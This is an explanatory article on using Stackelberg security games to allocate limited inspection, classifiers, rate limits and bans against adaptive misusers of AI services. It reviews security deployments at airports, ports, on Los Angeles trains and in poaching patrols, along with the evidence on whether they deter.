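# Allocating limited monitoring against adaptive misusers of AI systems using Stackelberg security games

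## The monitoring problem and the Stackelberg security game

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender and an attacker. The defender has too few guards or inspectors to protect everything and must decide how to spread them. The attacker observes that decision and then chooses where to strike. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in the 1930s studied markets in which one firm moves first and its rival reacts. Security agencies have used the model since 2007 to schedule airport checkpoints, air marshals and harbour patrols, and researchers have since proposed it for AI systems.

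Some users of an AI system are misusers, people or groups trying to get harmful help from it. The company that runs the system, the provider, cannot look closely at every request, and misusers change what they do once they find out what gets through.

### What a provider has to work with

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Very little of this traffic breaks any rule. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.4 Thinking* estimates that 99.95% of that model's outputs would comply with the company's harassment policy before any other safeguard is applied, so about one output in two thousand would violate that one policy. This rate is only a rough guide to misuse because it measures outputs rather than intentions, and so misses misusers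 whose requests all look innocent. Organised misuse is rarer still, at least the part that providers find and publish. OpenAI had disrupted and reported just over 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers, hackers and covert influence operations, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests and also use other safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes layers of classifiers, later detection and disruption of threats on top of refusals. Three instruments matter for allocating effort, and each is scarce in a different way.

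A classifier is an automated test that scores each exchange (one user query together with the model's answer) and flags those that look harmful. A flag may block the answer, trigger a closer check or bring in a human reviewer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduces the computation this requires. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic, and a more accurate one that needs more computation examines only the exchanges the first one flags, which were about 10% of the total in one version of the system. The first classifier still accounted for roughly 77% of the computation because it runs on every exchange. In a trial alongside the live service, the final version flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. On traffic the size of ChatGPT's, a rate of 0.05% would mean 1.25 million flags a day.

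A provider can check everything quickly, but it has to ration close review. It also has to limit how often it flags honest users, because false flags try their patience.

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can send in a given time. OpenAI says it uses rate limits to protect against abuse and keep access fair for everyone. Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Rate limits*, lists standard limits of 4,000 to 13,000 requests a minute for Claude Opus 5.5, depending on the customer's tier, and monthly spending caps of $500 to $200,000. New customers may start below those figures while they build up a history.

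Human reviewers examine flagged exchanges or accounts and decide whether someone has broken the rules. At OpenAI, they look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns of behaviour over time, because automated systems can detect a worrying signal but miss what the user meant (*Our commitment to community safety*, 2026). Of the three instruments, human review grows most slowly with traffic.

The usual penalty is a ban, which closes the misuser's account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also lists warnings and restricted access. OpenAI may extend a ban to the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, up from the 1.45 million reported for the previous half-year. These totals include people who are not misusers in the sense used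 here, because Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or connecting from unsupported regions. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans.

### The elements of the game

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) sets out the standard formal definition of a security game. The attacker may attack any one target on a list. The defender has resources, such as patrols, dogs or inspectors, but too few to cover every target. An allocation specifies which targets the resources cover on a given occasion.

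Each target has four payoffs, two for the attacker and two for the defender, depending on whether the target is covered when it is attacked. The attacker's payoff is higher if the target is uncovered, and the defender's is higher if it is covered. As Sinha, Fang and colleagues point out in *Stackelberg Security Games*, the outcome depends only on which target the attacker chose and whether it was covered at the time. The two sides' payoffs need not mirror each other, because an attacker may care about publicity or the cost of mounting the attack in ways that matter little to the defender.

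A defender who always uses the same allocation leaves the same targets open every day. The defender can therefore choose a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over possible allocations, and draw the actual allocation from it each time. A target's coverage, written *c*, is the probability that the drawn allocation covers it. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one allocation covers the first and second of three targets, and another covers the second and third. If the defender uses each allocation half the time, the targets' coverage is 0.5, 1 and 0.5.

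The attacker knows these probabilities but not the day's draw. For any target, then, the attacker can work out

expected payoff = *c* × (covered payoff) + (1 − *c*) × (uncovered payoff)

and the defender's expected payoff has the same form with the defender's own two numbers.

Almost all of this literature uses the strong Stackelberg equilibrium as its solution concept. The attacker picks the target with the highest expected payoff, given the coverage. If several targets tie, the attacker picks the one best for the defender. The defender anticipates these choices and commits to the coverage that leads to its best result. There is a reasonable argument for the tie-breaking rule, even though the rule seems far too generous to the defender, and a numerical example makes that argument easier to follow.

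### Two request domains and one unit of inspection

Suppose a provider sorts its sensitive requests into two domains, A and B. It has one unit of close inspection, which can cover all of one domain or be split between the two. A misuser who succeeds without being inspected gains 8 in domain A and 4 in domain B. A misuser whose attempt is inspected loses 2 in either domain. The game is zero-sum, so the provider loses whatever the misuser gains.

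If *c* is the coverage of A, the coverage of B is 1 − *c*. The misuser expects

- from A: −2*c* + 8(1 − *c*) = 8 − 10*c*
- from B: −2(1 − *c*) + 4*c* = −2 + 6*c*

and goes wherever the larger number is.

| Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Misuser expects from A | Misuser expects from B | Misuser gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

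If the provider always guards the more valuable domain, the misuser switches to the other one. An even split is better, but it leaves A the more attractive target. As long as one domain offers the misuser a higher expected payoff, the provider can reduce the misuser's best option by moving some inspection to that domain. The best split therefore makes the two payoffs equal. Setting 8 − 10*c* equal to −2 + 6*c* gives 16*c* = 10, so *c* = 0.625, and the misuser expects 1.75 from either domain.

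Giving A twice as much inspection as B because it is worth twice as much does slightly worse than the optimum. With coverage of two thirds for A and one third for B, the misuser gets a payoff of 2 from B. The optimum depends on both the domains' values and how much each unit of coverage reduces their attraction to the misuser (10 for A and 6 for B).

The best allocation also depends on the size of the budget. A provider with only 0.4 units should spend all of it on A, because a misuser has no reason to choose B until the expected payoff from A has fallen to 4. Anything beyond 0.4 units should be split between the two domains, with five eighths going to B. At about 1.47 units, the misuser's expected payoff reaches zero in both domains, so a misuser who could do something else with the time has no reason to attempt misuse.

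The same procedure works for longer lists. An, Kiekintveld and Jiang, in *Stackelberg Games with Applications to Security*, work through a case with one air marshal and four flights, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to an attacker if unguarded and nothing if guarded. They raise coverage of the most valuable flight until it is no better for the attacker than the second, then raise coverage of both until they are no better than the third, and continue until the marshal's time runs out. Coverage ends at 0.54, 0.38, 0.08 and zero. The attacker can then expect about 1.85 from any of the first three flights but only 1 from the fourth, even though it is unguarded. Leaving a target completely unguarded can therefore be the right decision, even if it might be awkward to defend afterwards.

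### Why committing first can help

In ordinary game theory, both sides usually choose at the same time, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. An and Tambe use a small table in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG)* to show how the result can change when one side, the leader, moves first in full view of the other, the follower. The leader chooses a row and the follower a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

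| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Leader plays b** | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays a, which scores one point more than b whatever the follower does. The follower can predict this and plays c, so the leader gets 3.

If the leader commits to b before the follower chooses, the follower's best response is d and the leader gets 4. The leader does better by committing to a coin toss between a and b. The follower then expects 0.5 from c and 1 from d, so it still plays d, and the leader expects 4.5. The leader can raise the probability of a to two thirds, where the follower values c and d equally, and expect 4.67 if the follower still plays d. Above two thirds, the follower switches to c. These gains all depend on the follower believing the commitment. If the follower suspects that the leader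 will actually play a every time, it goes back to c and the leader gets 3 again.

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that the advantage is general, in the sense that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. "At least as well" leaves room for no gain at all, though, and in a zero-sum game there is none. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the two solutions then coincide. In the two-domain example the provider would choose 0.625 and 0.375 even if the misuser could see nothing. Without that view the misuser would go to A three times in eight and to B five times in eight, and would still expect 1.75. What helps the provider in that example is the mixing, which brings the misuser's gain down from 4 to 1.75. Announcing the mix adds nothing to that, and costs nothing either.

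Commitment starts to matter when the defender and the attacker value the targets differently. Sinha and colleagues give an example with four targets and two resources. The second-to-last column shows the equilibrium coverage.

| Target | Attacker: covered / uncovered | Defender: covered / uncovered | Coverage | Defender expects if attacked here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 / 1 | 0 / −1 | 1/2 | −0.5 |
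| 2 | −4 / 2 | −1 / −2 | 1/3 | −1.67 |
| 3 | −4 / 4 | 0 / −3 | 1/2 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −5 / 10 | −2 / −10 | 2/3 | −4.67 |

With this coverage, every target is worth exactly zero to the attacker, but the defender would much prefer an attack on target 1. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor and so attacks target 1. The argument for this rule is that the defender can move a very small amount of coverage from target 1 to the other three, which makes target 1 strictly the attacker's best choice and barely reduces the defender's expected utility.

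In simultaneous play, the defender cannot steer the attack this way. The coverage is the same, but the attacker has to spread attacks over all four targets in proportions that give the defender no reason to reallocate coverage. The defender's expected payoff is then about −1.32 instead of −0.5.

The coverage is the same in both cases because of a more general result. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that every strong Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy in a large class of security games, those in which a resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. This condition holds whenever each resource covers a single target. A defender in such a game can therefore use the Stackelberg coverage without knowing whether the attacker is watching. The result fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once.

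### Three assumptions about the attacker

The basic game assumes that the attacker knows the coverage. Someone planning to attack an airport can sit outside and count checkpoints for weeks. Korzhyk and colleagues acknowledge that other attackers may act without this knowledge, particularly when it is difficult to get or when the security measures are hard to see, as with undercover officers. A provider's inspection is also mostly hidden, though a misuser can learn something about it from which requests get an answer.

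It also assumes that the attacker compares expected payoffs without error and always picks the best option. An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013), in *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, call full rationality an unrealistic assumption. Their system for the port of Boston replaced it with quantal response, a model of imperfect choice in which an attacker picks better options more often, but not always. This affects the calculations above, because an optimum built on exact indifference relies on the attacker noticing small differences in payoff.

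The last assumption is that the attacker strikes one target, once. In the games that An and Tambe class as infrastructure security, a single attack ends the game, and the defender may keep the same mixed strategy for months beforehand. They class poaching separately because many poachers attack at the same time and return repeatedly, and the defender revises the plan after each round of reports. Of the assumptions, this one looks the furthest from a provider's situation. A misuser loses very little when a request is refused, an account with Anthropic's standard limits can send thousands of requests a minute, and a ban stops the misuser only if the provider can recognise them when they use another account.

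## Deployments at airports, ports and on trains

A research group at the University of Southern California supplied the software that US security agencies used to plan patrols with Stackelberg games. *Game Theory for Security*, by Tambe, Jain and colleagues, describes five of these systems, and trials of a sixth began in 2013.

| System | User and task | Start | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
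| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police: road checkpoints and dog patrols | August 2007 | In use in 2013 |
| IRIS | Federal Air Marshal Service: marshals on international flights | October 2009 | In use in 2013 |
| GUARDS | Transportation Security Administration (TSA): varied security activities at airports | Tests in 2009 | Under evaluation in 2013 |
| PROTECT | Coast Guard: boat patrols in Boston | April 2011 | In use in Boston, on test in other ports |
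| TRUSTS | Los Angeles Sheriff's Department: fare inspections on trains | Trials by 2012 | MOPSS took over its task |
| MOPSS | The same department: fare evasion, terrorism and crime | Trials in 2013 | Field results in 2014 |

The evidence on how well these deployments work is much better for trains than for airports and ports, because people ride trains without a ticket every day, while terrorist attacks on airports and ports are very rare.

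### Airports and air marshals

ARMOR sets where and when the Los Angeles airport police run vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and which of the eight terminals their bomb-sniffing dogs patrol. Because the police don't know what type of attacker they may face, the software solves a Bayesian game with several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and estimated probability. It searches for the mixed strategy that does best on average across these types.

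*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and rotated through the locations in a fixed order. Anyone who wrote down the order could work out which road would have the checkpoint on a given date. With ARMOR, the police ran several checkpoints at once and moved them during the day. But a larger security budget paid for the extra checkpoints, so in a simple before-and-after comparison, the effect of the added money would be wrongly attributed to the software.

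In calculations with ARMOR's own model, three dog teams on its schedule give the police a higher expected payoff than six teams sent to terminals uniformly at random. With equal numbers of teams, ARMOR could not do worse, because it computes the best schedule against attackers who have the model's payoffs and respond optimally. The size of the advantage is informative only if real attackers are like that. When Taylor and colleagues quadrupled the police's loss from successful attacks, the schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two, though they warn that other errors in the payoffs could alter it a great deal. ARMOR's schedules also beat uniform random ones in laboratory games in which paid volunteers tried to steal treasure from pirates.

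There is less evidence from the airport itself. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, including 22 guns in one stop, and made five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call these figures encouraging but not conclusive. The arrest statistics needed for a comparison with earlier years, or with other security measures, were too sensitive to share with researchers. *Security Applications*, by Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, adds that the police reported more arrests for drugs and concealed firearms after ARMOR came into use. However, someone with a gun in the car near an airport is not necessarily planning to attack it, and more checkpoints would find more guns however they were scheduled. The police could override the software's schedules but rarely did, which at least suggests that they found them sensible.

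IRIS does a similar job for the Federal Air Marshal Service, on a much larger scale. Ten marshals can be assigned to 100 flights in about 17 trillion ways, and the service has to cover thousands of flights a day. Each marshal's sequence of flights must also leave time to board and get off. ARMOR's algorithm could not handle a problem this large, so the researchers wrote a faster one. Pita and colleagues say that a model of this size may need thousands or even hundreds of thousands of separate payoff values, too many to ask experts for one by one. IRIS therefore derives each flight's value from its attributes. A pilot deployment began in October 2009 after an extensive internal review.

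The TSA wanted GUARDS for its airport security work beyond screening every passenger. That work covers hundreds of possible activities and many kinds of threat, and the agency cannot do all of it all the time. It tested an early version at the Pittsburgh and Los Angeles airports in 2009, aiming to use the system at more than 400 airports. In 2013, An and colleagues still described it as under evaluation.

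### Boat patrols in Boston

PROTECT plans the Coast Guard's patrols of critical infrastructure in the port of Boston. A boat crew travels between places, can do a thorough or a quick job at each one, and has to be back at base on time, so planning a patrol involves more than choosing which targets to cover.

The designers first treated every target as a separate stop. Shieh, An and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, give three reasons for dropping this idea. Someone would have had to work out the boat's travel time between hundreds of pairs of targets, crews can often watch several targets at once, and such detailed orders looked like micromanagement. The final design groups nearby targets into patrol areas and turns patrols into strategies as follows:

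1. The software lists every route that starts and ends at the base and fits within the time limit, with a choice of activities at each area.
2. Each activity has an effectiveness, which is the probability that it stops an attack on a target in that area. Longer activities are more effective. If stopping an attack on a target is worth 150 to the Coast Guard and failing to stop it is worth −50, an activity with an effectiveness of 0.5 gives 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × (−50) = 50.
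3. Many routes protect the targets equally well. It makes no difference to the payoffs whether the crew does its thorough check of the base area on the way out or on the way back. The software merges such routes into one strategy and discards any strategy that is never better than another.
4. It then solves the game for the probability of each remaining strategy, using quantal response to allow for attackers who choose imperfectly.
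5. Finally, it draws a strategy, picks one of the matching routes uniformly at random and chooses a random hour of departure.

A risk analysis firm supplied the value of each target, based on factors such as economic damage and loss of life. For simplicity, the first version treated the game as zero-sum.

Random schedules did not always look random to the people using them. One user noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. during a 60-day test and asked whether the program had a fault. If each of 60 patrols is equally likely to start in any of the 24 hours, the probability that a particular hour never comes up is (23/24)^60, or about 8%. On average, about two hours will therefore be missing, which matches what the user saw. An and colleagues eventually prepared a briefing on probability and sampling for non-specialists.

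They also published graphs of how often boats visited each patrol area on each day of the week, before and after PROTECT. Before PROTECT, patrols peaked on one day and were scarce on another, and the more valuable areas sometimes got fewer visits than less valuable ones. Afterwards, the quiet day disappeared and the valuable areas got consistently more visits. The authors withheld the numbers for security reasons, and the Coast Guard had redrawn the patrol areas in the meantime, so the graphs are not exactly comparable. They are still fairly good evidence that the schedules became harder to predict from the day of the week.

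The Coast Guard set up a team of mock attackers to judge the port of Boston from the viewpoint of someone linked to al-Qaeda. The team assessed the port before and after PROTECT and concluded that deterrence had increased, though An and colleagues give no scores. Other evidence was consistent with this. Crews reported some illegal activity in the port, where there had been no documented reports before, and companies there remarked that the Coast Guard "seems to be everywhere, all the time", although the number of boats had not increased.

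It is hard to know how much of this improvement was due to the software. The Coast Guard did not track a similar port without PROTECT over the same period to compare with Boston. Crews also received new patrol guidance at about the same time, and An and colleagues credit the improvement to the guidance and PROTECT together. The guidance came from the mock-attacker team, so the team was judging patrols it had helped to improve.

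The U.S. Coast Guard regarded the deployment as a success. In a later, undated account, it said that Boston was still using PROTECT and that tests were under way in New York and in Los Angeles and Long Beach before a planned release to the whole service.

### Fare inspections in Los Angeles

Passengers on the Los Angeles Metro could board without passing a ticket barrier, and officers checked tickets on trains and at stations. The system had about 300,000 riders a day and lost an estimated $5.6 million a year to fare evasion. *TRUSTS* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) models the inspections as a Stackelberg game in which riders learn how likely an inspection is and then decide whether to buy a ticket. The sheriff's department wants to maximise combined revenue from tickets and fines, so a rider who buys a ticket because of the patrols counts as a gain, even though officers never catch that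 rider evading a fare.

In practice, officers who stopped to write a citation missed their next train and could no longer follow the rest of a fixed timetable. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) addressed this with MOPSS, the Multi-Operation Patrol Scheduling System, which sets probabilities for the officers' next move at every place and time they might reach. When officers fall behind, a phone app draws a new schedule starting from where they are.

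In July and August 2013 the researchers tested MOPSS on the Blue Line, which has 22 stations. A team of two officers patrolled for up to two hours on each of 21 weekdays. On 11 days they followed MOPSS schedules, and on the other 10 they followed schedules made by picking among the possible moves with equal probability. The officers did not know which kind they had. If a schedule seemed to send them somewhere unproductive, they could go to a better place and ask for a new schedule from there. They did this on eight of the ten days with random schedules and never with MOPSS, so the test compared MOPSS with random schedules that experienced officers had improved.

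| Per 30 minutes of patrol | MOPSS | Random, adjusted by officers |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Violations | 5.03 | 3.07 |
| Captures (warnings, citations and arrests) | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Captures per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

Delle Fave and colleagues report that the differences in the first four rows are statistically significant. They treated each half-hour of patrol as an independent sample, for a total of about 54. But half-hours on the same day share the same two officers, so the effective sample is closer to 21 days. This makes the statistical evidence somewhat weaker than it appears, though a 63% increase in captures is still large.

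The last row, calculated from the others, shows that officers caught about 16 people per 100 checked with either kind of schedule. MOPSS did better because it sent officers to places where they could check more passengers, as its designers intended. Simply keeping officers at the busiest stations might have done as well over three weeks, but the researchers had no time to test that plan. They argue that riders would eventually learn to avoid the checks, which is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

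The trial also cannot show whether MOPSS deters fare evasion, because captures measure detection. Suppose officers check 100 passengers on each of two lines. On one line 16% of riders have no ticket, and on the other only 4% have none because patrols have deterred the rest. The officers will make 16 captures on the first line and four on the second, so patrols will look more successful on the line where deterrence has failed. A provider that counts blocked requests or banned accounts has the same problem, since either count can rise because detection has improved or because more people are attempting misuse.

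Delle Fave and colleagues do not claim that riders had learned the schedule. Patrols lasted at most two hours a day for 21 days, so riders had little chance to work out the probabilities. MOPSS and the random schedules also ran on the same line in the same summer, so any deterrent effect would have reduced evasion under both. Measuring deterrence would have required separate lines, a longer trial and a count of how many riders had tickets.

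### A terrorism exercise and a crime trial

The same researchers compared MOPSS with human schedulers in an exercise that simulated the response to a terrorist threat against the Metro. Eighty security personnel patrolled ten stations. Expert schedulers from the sheriff's department planned the session from 9 a.m. to noon, and MOPSS planned the one from 1 to 4 p.m. Each plan had 450 minutes of patrolling, with 24 activities by single teams and six by teams working together.

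Two published versions differ on the size of the exercise. The full paper gives 14 teams, 12 hours and three sessions. A two-page summary, which Delle Fave and colleagues also published under the same main title in 2014, gives 23 teams, eight hours and two sessions. Each session consisted of three hours of patrolling and one of debriefing. The third only tested whether officers could keep to MOPSS schedules for longer, so the comparison with human schedulers took up eight of the 12 hours, which matches the summary. Neither version explains the difference in the number of teams.

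Security experts stationed on the platforms filled in a questionnaire every half-hour, without knowing who had planned the patrols. They rated how far they agreed with statements about security at the station. The summary mentions 12 statements and reports that MOPSS scored higher on all but one. The exception was whether the schedule had stopped officers from completing an action, which was hard to judge without seeing the schedule. The full paper mentions 11 statements and reports that MOPSS scored higher on all of them, but the difference was statistically significant for only four, which were general statements on topics such as patrol efficiency and the feeling of safety.

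MOPSS may have done better because it sent the most capable teams to the most important stations and assigned each team a level of the station to patrol. The human schedulers left that choice to the teams, who sometimes ended up on the same level. Planning by hand also took a full day. However, the MOPSS schedules were always used in the afternoon, when the officers had already spent a morning patrolling the same line. No one in the exercise was trying to get past the patrols, so the ratings measure how secure the stations looked to experts.

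The crime trial was smaller still. The researchers assumed that thieves and robbers are more opportunistic than terrorists and move from station to station looking for a chance. The resulting schedule gave high coverage to two stations with a lot of recorded crime and to the stations next to them, where criminals might go to avoid the patrols. Two teams of two officers followed it for two hours on each of two days, making two arrests and writing five citations. The trial didn't compare this schedule with another, so it shows only that officers could follow the plan.

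### Measuring deterrence

Taylor and colleagues explain why the evidence from airports is so weak. Measuring deterrence directly requires knowing how many attacks the security measures discouraged, but abandoned plans usually leave no record. Foiled attacks are visible but very rare, and they are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts succeeded. Nobody knows, for example, how many weapons passed ARMOR's checkpoints unnoticed.

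The usual scientific test would be to switch the system on and off on different days and compare the results. Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical at best, and unethical at worst, for an airport. Mock attacks on live defences are expensive and can be dangerous if the guards aren't warned, but warning them makes the test less realistic. Researchers instead combine mathematical models, laboratory games, arrest records and expert opinion. Each has a different weakness, so agreement between them is some evidence that the system works, but none of them shows an attacker changing plans.

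It is not obvious what should count as success. Taylor and colleagues argue that a measure succeeds if it drives an attacker from Los Angeles airport to another target, because its purpose was to protect that airport. A national agency might reasonably disagree. Taylor and colleagues suggest giving attackers in the model other targets, or the option of not attacking, and seeing which they choose. The result then depends on the payoffs that the modeller assigns to those options.

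They contrast this with fraud detection. Fraud is frequent, companies have plenty of data on past cases, and investigators can often establish afterwards which alerts were right and which frauds the system missed. A company can also run several detection methods on the same live data. Like these companies, AI providers see a great deal of traffic and can run two classifiers side by side. But they find it harder to learn what they missed, because a victim of card fraud will usually complain to the bank, while a misuser who got help has no reason to tell the provider.

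In 2016, more than six years after the Federal Air Marshal Service began using IRIS, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the service chose its flights. GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) found that risk assessments guided only part of the deployment and identified three ways to take better account of risk. Evidently, an agency can buy a good scheduling system without applying the same logic to its whole operation.

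In a 2017 report, GAO recommended that TSA find ways to assess the deterrent effect of its passenger security measures, starting with air marshals. The Department of Homeland Security agreed. GAO also warned in the report, as quoted by Truthout, that extra marshals might at some point add little deterrence, and that TSA could not identify that point without better understanding the deterrent effect. From 2018 to 2021, TSA analysts studied what GAO describes as threat shifting, meaning how adversaries respond to the security measures they perceive. The analysts looked at how visible, frequent, credible, avoidable and predictable a measure is, and a Stackelberg model has to represent much the same features.

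By August 2024, the air marshals and TSA had largely implemented GAO's recommendations from 2016 to 2021, according to GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2024). GAO had asked TSA only to explore and pursue methods of measuring deterrence, so TSA could implement that recommendation without having measured it. Between 2019 and 2023, TSA lent air marshals to the operation on the southwest border, sometimes in groups of 200 or more. These deployments might have shown what happens when fewer marshals are on aircraft, but the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that TSA could not assess how the marshals' absence had affected their normal work, because it had set no measurable baseline goals for that work, FEDweek reported.

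### The savings estimates

Supporters of security games sometimes say the systems have saved more than $100 million. The figure appears to come from a series of benefit-cost studies for the Department of Homeland Security. Von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, summarise 25 of them, including three on systems described above.

| System | Cost (2017 dollars) | Median estimate of net benefit |
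|---|---|---|
| IRIS | $1.75 million | $529.8 million |
| PROTECT | $0.71 million | $35.5 million |
| ARMOR | $1.06 million | $29.0 million |

The total is about $594 million, so "over $100 million" if anything understates the studies' conclusions. Nearly nine tenths of it comes from IRIS. Much of the total is not money that an agency saved. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues classify ARMOR's benefit as cost savings but PROTECT's as reduced vulnerability, meaning they put a dollar value on a lower chance of a successful attack. They describe such estimates as accurate to an order of magnitude.

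The evaluators worked at CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California that had also channelled government funding to research on ARMOR and MOPSS. Peer reviewers judged their analyses favourably. Still, benefits exceeded costs in all 25 cases selected for study, which suggests the selection favoured successful projects.

An analyst valuing a reduction in risk would normally need to know how likely an attack was beforehand. Thrift and von Winterfeldt, in *Risk-Informed Benefit–Cost Analysis for Homeland Security R&D*, describe how the team did this for Coast Guard protection of ferries in New York. They scaled worldwide data on ferry attacks to New York, used models and expert judgement for the chance that an attack would succeed, and estimated the losses from past attacks. They found the probabilities much harder to estimate than the losses.

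In *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, a study of airport patrols and air marshals, Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020) show how to value a relative increase in security without knowing the absolute level, if one makes a "rationality assumption". The idea seems to be that a rational agency keeps buying security until the last dollar buys a dollar's worth. If better scheduling provides, say, 5% more security from the same budget, its value is roughly what the agency would have had to pay to get that 5% another way. This would help explain why IRIS dominates the total, since even a small percentage gain in a very expensive programme is worth a lot.

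The assumption is open to challenge. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the air marshals cost more than $1 billion a year and produce less than 10 cents of benefit per dollar. If that is right, the agency was paying far more for security than it was worth, and valuing improvements by what the agency spends would overstate them about tenfold. The percentage improvement is also uncertain, because without measurements of what attackers do, it has to be estimated from models and judgement. IRIS could still have been a good investment, since a tenth of its estimated benefit would be about 30 times its cost.

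## Poaching patrols and field trials of unpredictable enforcement

Poachers, drunk drivers and sellers of illegal fish offend far more often than terrorists attack airports, so researchers can count the offences and compare different kinds of enforcement. Many of these offenders, like misusers of AI systems, are repeat offenders and have time to learn what the inspectors are doing.

### From a repeated game to a prediction system

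Rangers in large parks search for wire snares, which poachers hide in the grass to catch animals. PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, began as a Stackelberg game for planning the rangers' patrols. Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) describe in *PAWS* how planners divide the park into one-kilometre squares and treat each square as a target, whose value to a poacher depends mainly on how many animals live there. Poachers observe the coverage and choose a square, though not always the best one. Every few months the planners analyse the latest patrol records and set up a new game.

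The first trials, in Uganda and Malaysia in 2014, had problems with the terrain. One suggested route in Uganda went straight across a body of water. Patrollers on foot also could not achieve some of the coverage probabilities. Suppose a park has four squares, the base camp is in the first, and each possible route covers the first square and one other. Coverage of the first square must then be at least as high as coverage of the other three combined. A plan with 0.8 for the first square and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 for the others is impossible, because the other three add up to 1.2. The later version builds its routes from ridgelines and streams, which animals, poachers and patrollers all tend to follow. It also treats the value of each square as a range, because nobody knows exactly where the animals are.

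On 130 km of PAWS patrols in Malaysia, patrollers found 0.86 signs of human activity per kilometre, compared with 0.57 on 625 km of earlier patrols. Fang and colleagues concede that this is not a fair comparison, because the earlier patrols were surveying tigers.

By 2019 PAWS had become mainly a prediction system. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, describe its two stages:

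1. A machine-learning model estimates how likely rangers are to find signs of poaching in each square if they patrol a given distance there. It uses past patrol records, features such as rivers, roads and villages, and the amount of patrolling in the previous period.
2. A planner chooses the mix of routes with the highest total of expected finds, given that every patrol must start and end at a patrol post.

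The designers made this change partly because a game requires the poachers' payoffs and the rangers' chance of finding a snare, and both were unknown. But rangers had years of records, and more than 800 protected areas already kept theirs in the same software, SMART. Xu and colleagues add that the more elaborate game models used no real data and took too long to solve for parks with thousands of squares.

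Little of the original game remained. Formally, the rangers still commit to a mixed strategy, and a poacher in each square still decides whether to set snares. But poachers cannot move between squares, so the model leaves out the switching between targets that determined the best split in the two-domain example. The model uses the previous period's patrols in its predictions in case they deter poachers, but the current period's patrols matter mainly because rangers who walk further find more.

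The objective also changed. TRUSTS, the Los Angeles fare inspection system, rewarded deterrence. Rangers instead score one point for each attack they detect and nothing for a square that poachers avoid, so the planner has no reason to deter poachers.

### What rangers' records leave out

When rangers find a snare, they know that someone has been poaching there. When they find nothing, they may have missed a well-hidden snare or walked through a different part of the square. Their records are therefore reliable where they found poaching but unreliable where they found none.

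Recorded poaching can also be extremely rare. In Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, 72 rangers cover 4,300 square kilometres and travel by motorbike, which makes snares harder to spot. Six years of patrols there produced 43,269 records, each covering one square over a few months, and only 155 of them (0.36%) showed any poaching. In two Ugandan parks, Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls, the figures were 4.7% and 14.3%. It is hard to know how much of this difference comes from the amount of poaching and how much from the rangers' chances of finding snares.

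Patrol records can reinforce the uneven patrolling that produced them. Suppose two valleys have equally many snares, and rangers find one for every 5 km they walk. If they walk 40 km in the first valley and 10 km in the second, they will record eight snares in the first and two in the second. A model that ignores the distances will estimate that the first valley has four times as many snares. Rangers who follow that estimate will patrol the first valley even more, and the next season's records will be more lopsided.

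Xu and colleagues deal with this by training a set of models. For each one, they keep every record of poaching but discard the "no poaching" records from squares where rangers walked less than a certain distance. This raised a standard accuracy score by 0.10 on average. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen square with recorded poaching above one without, so guessing scores 0.5. The test data came from the same kind of patrols, though, so the score measures how well the models predict what rangers will record. It is little evidence of how well they predict poaching in squares that rangers never visit.

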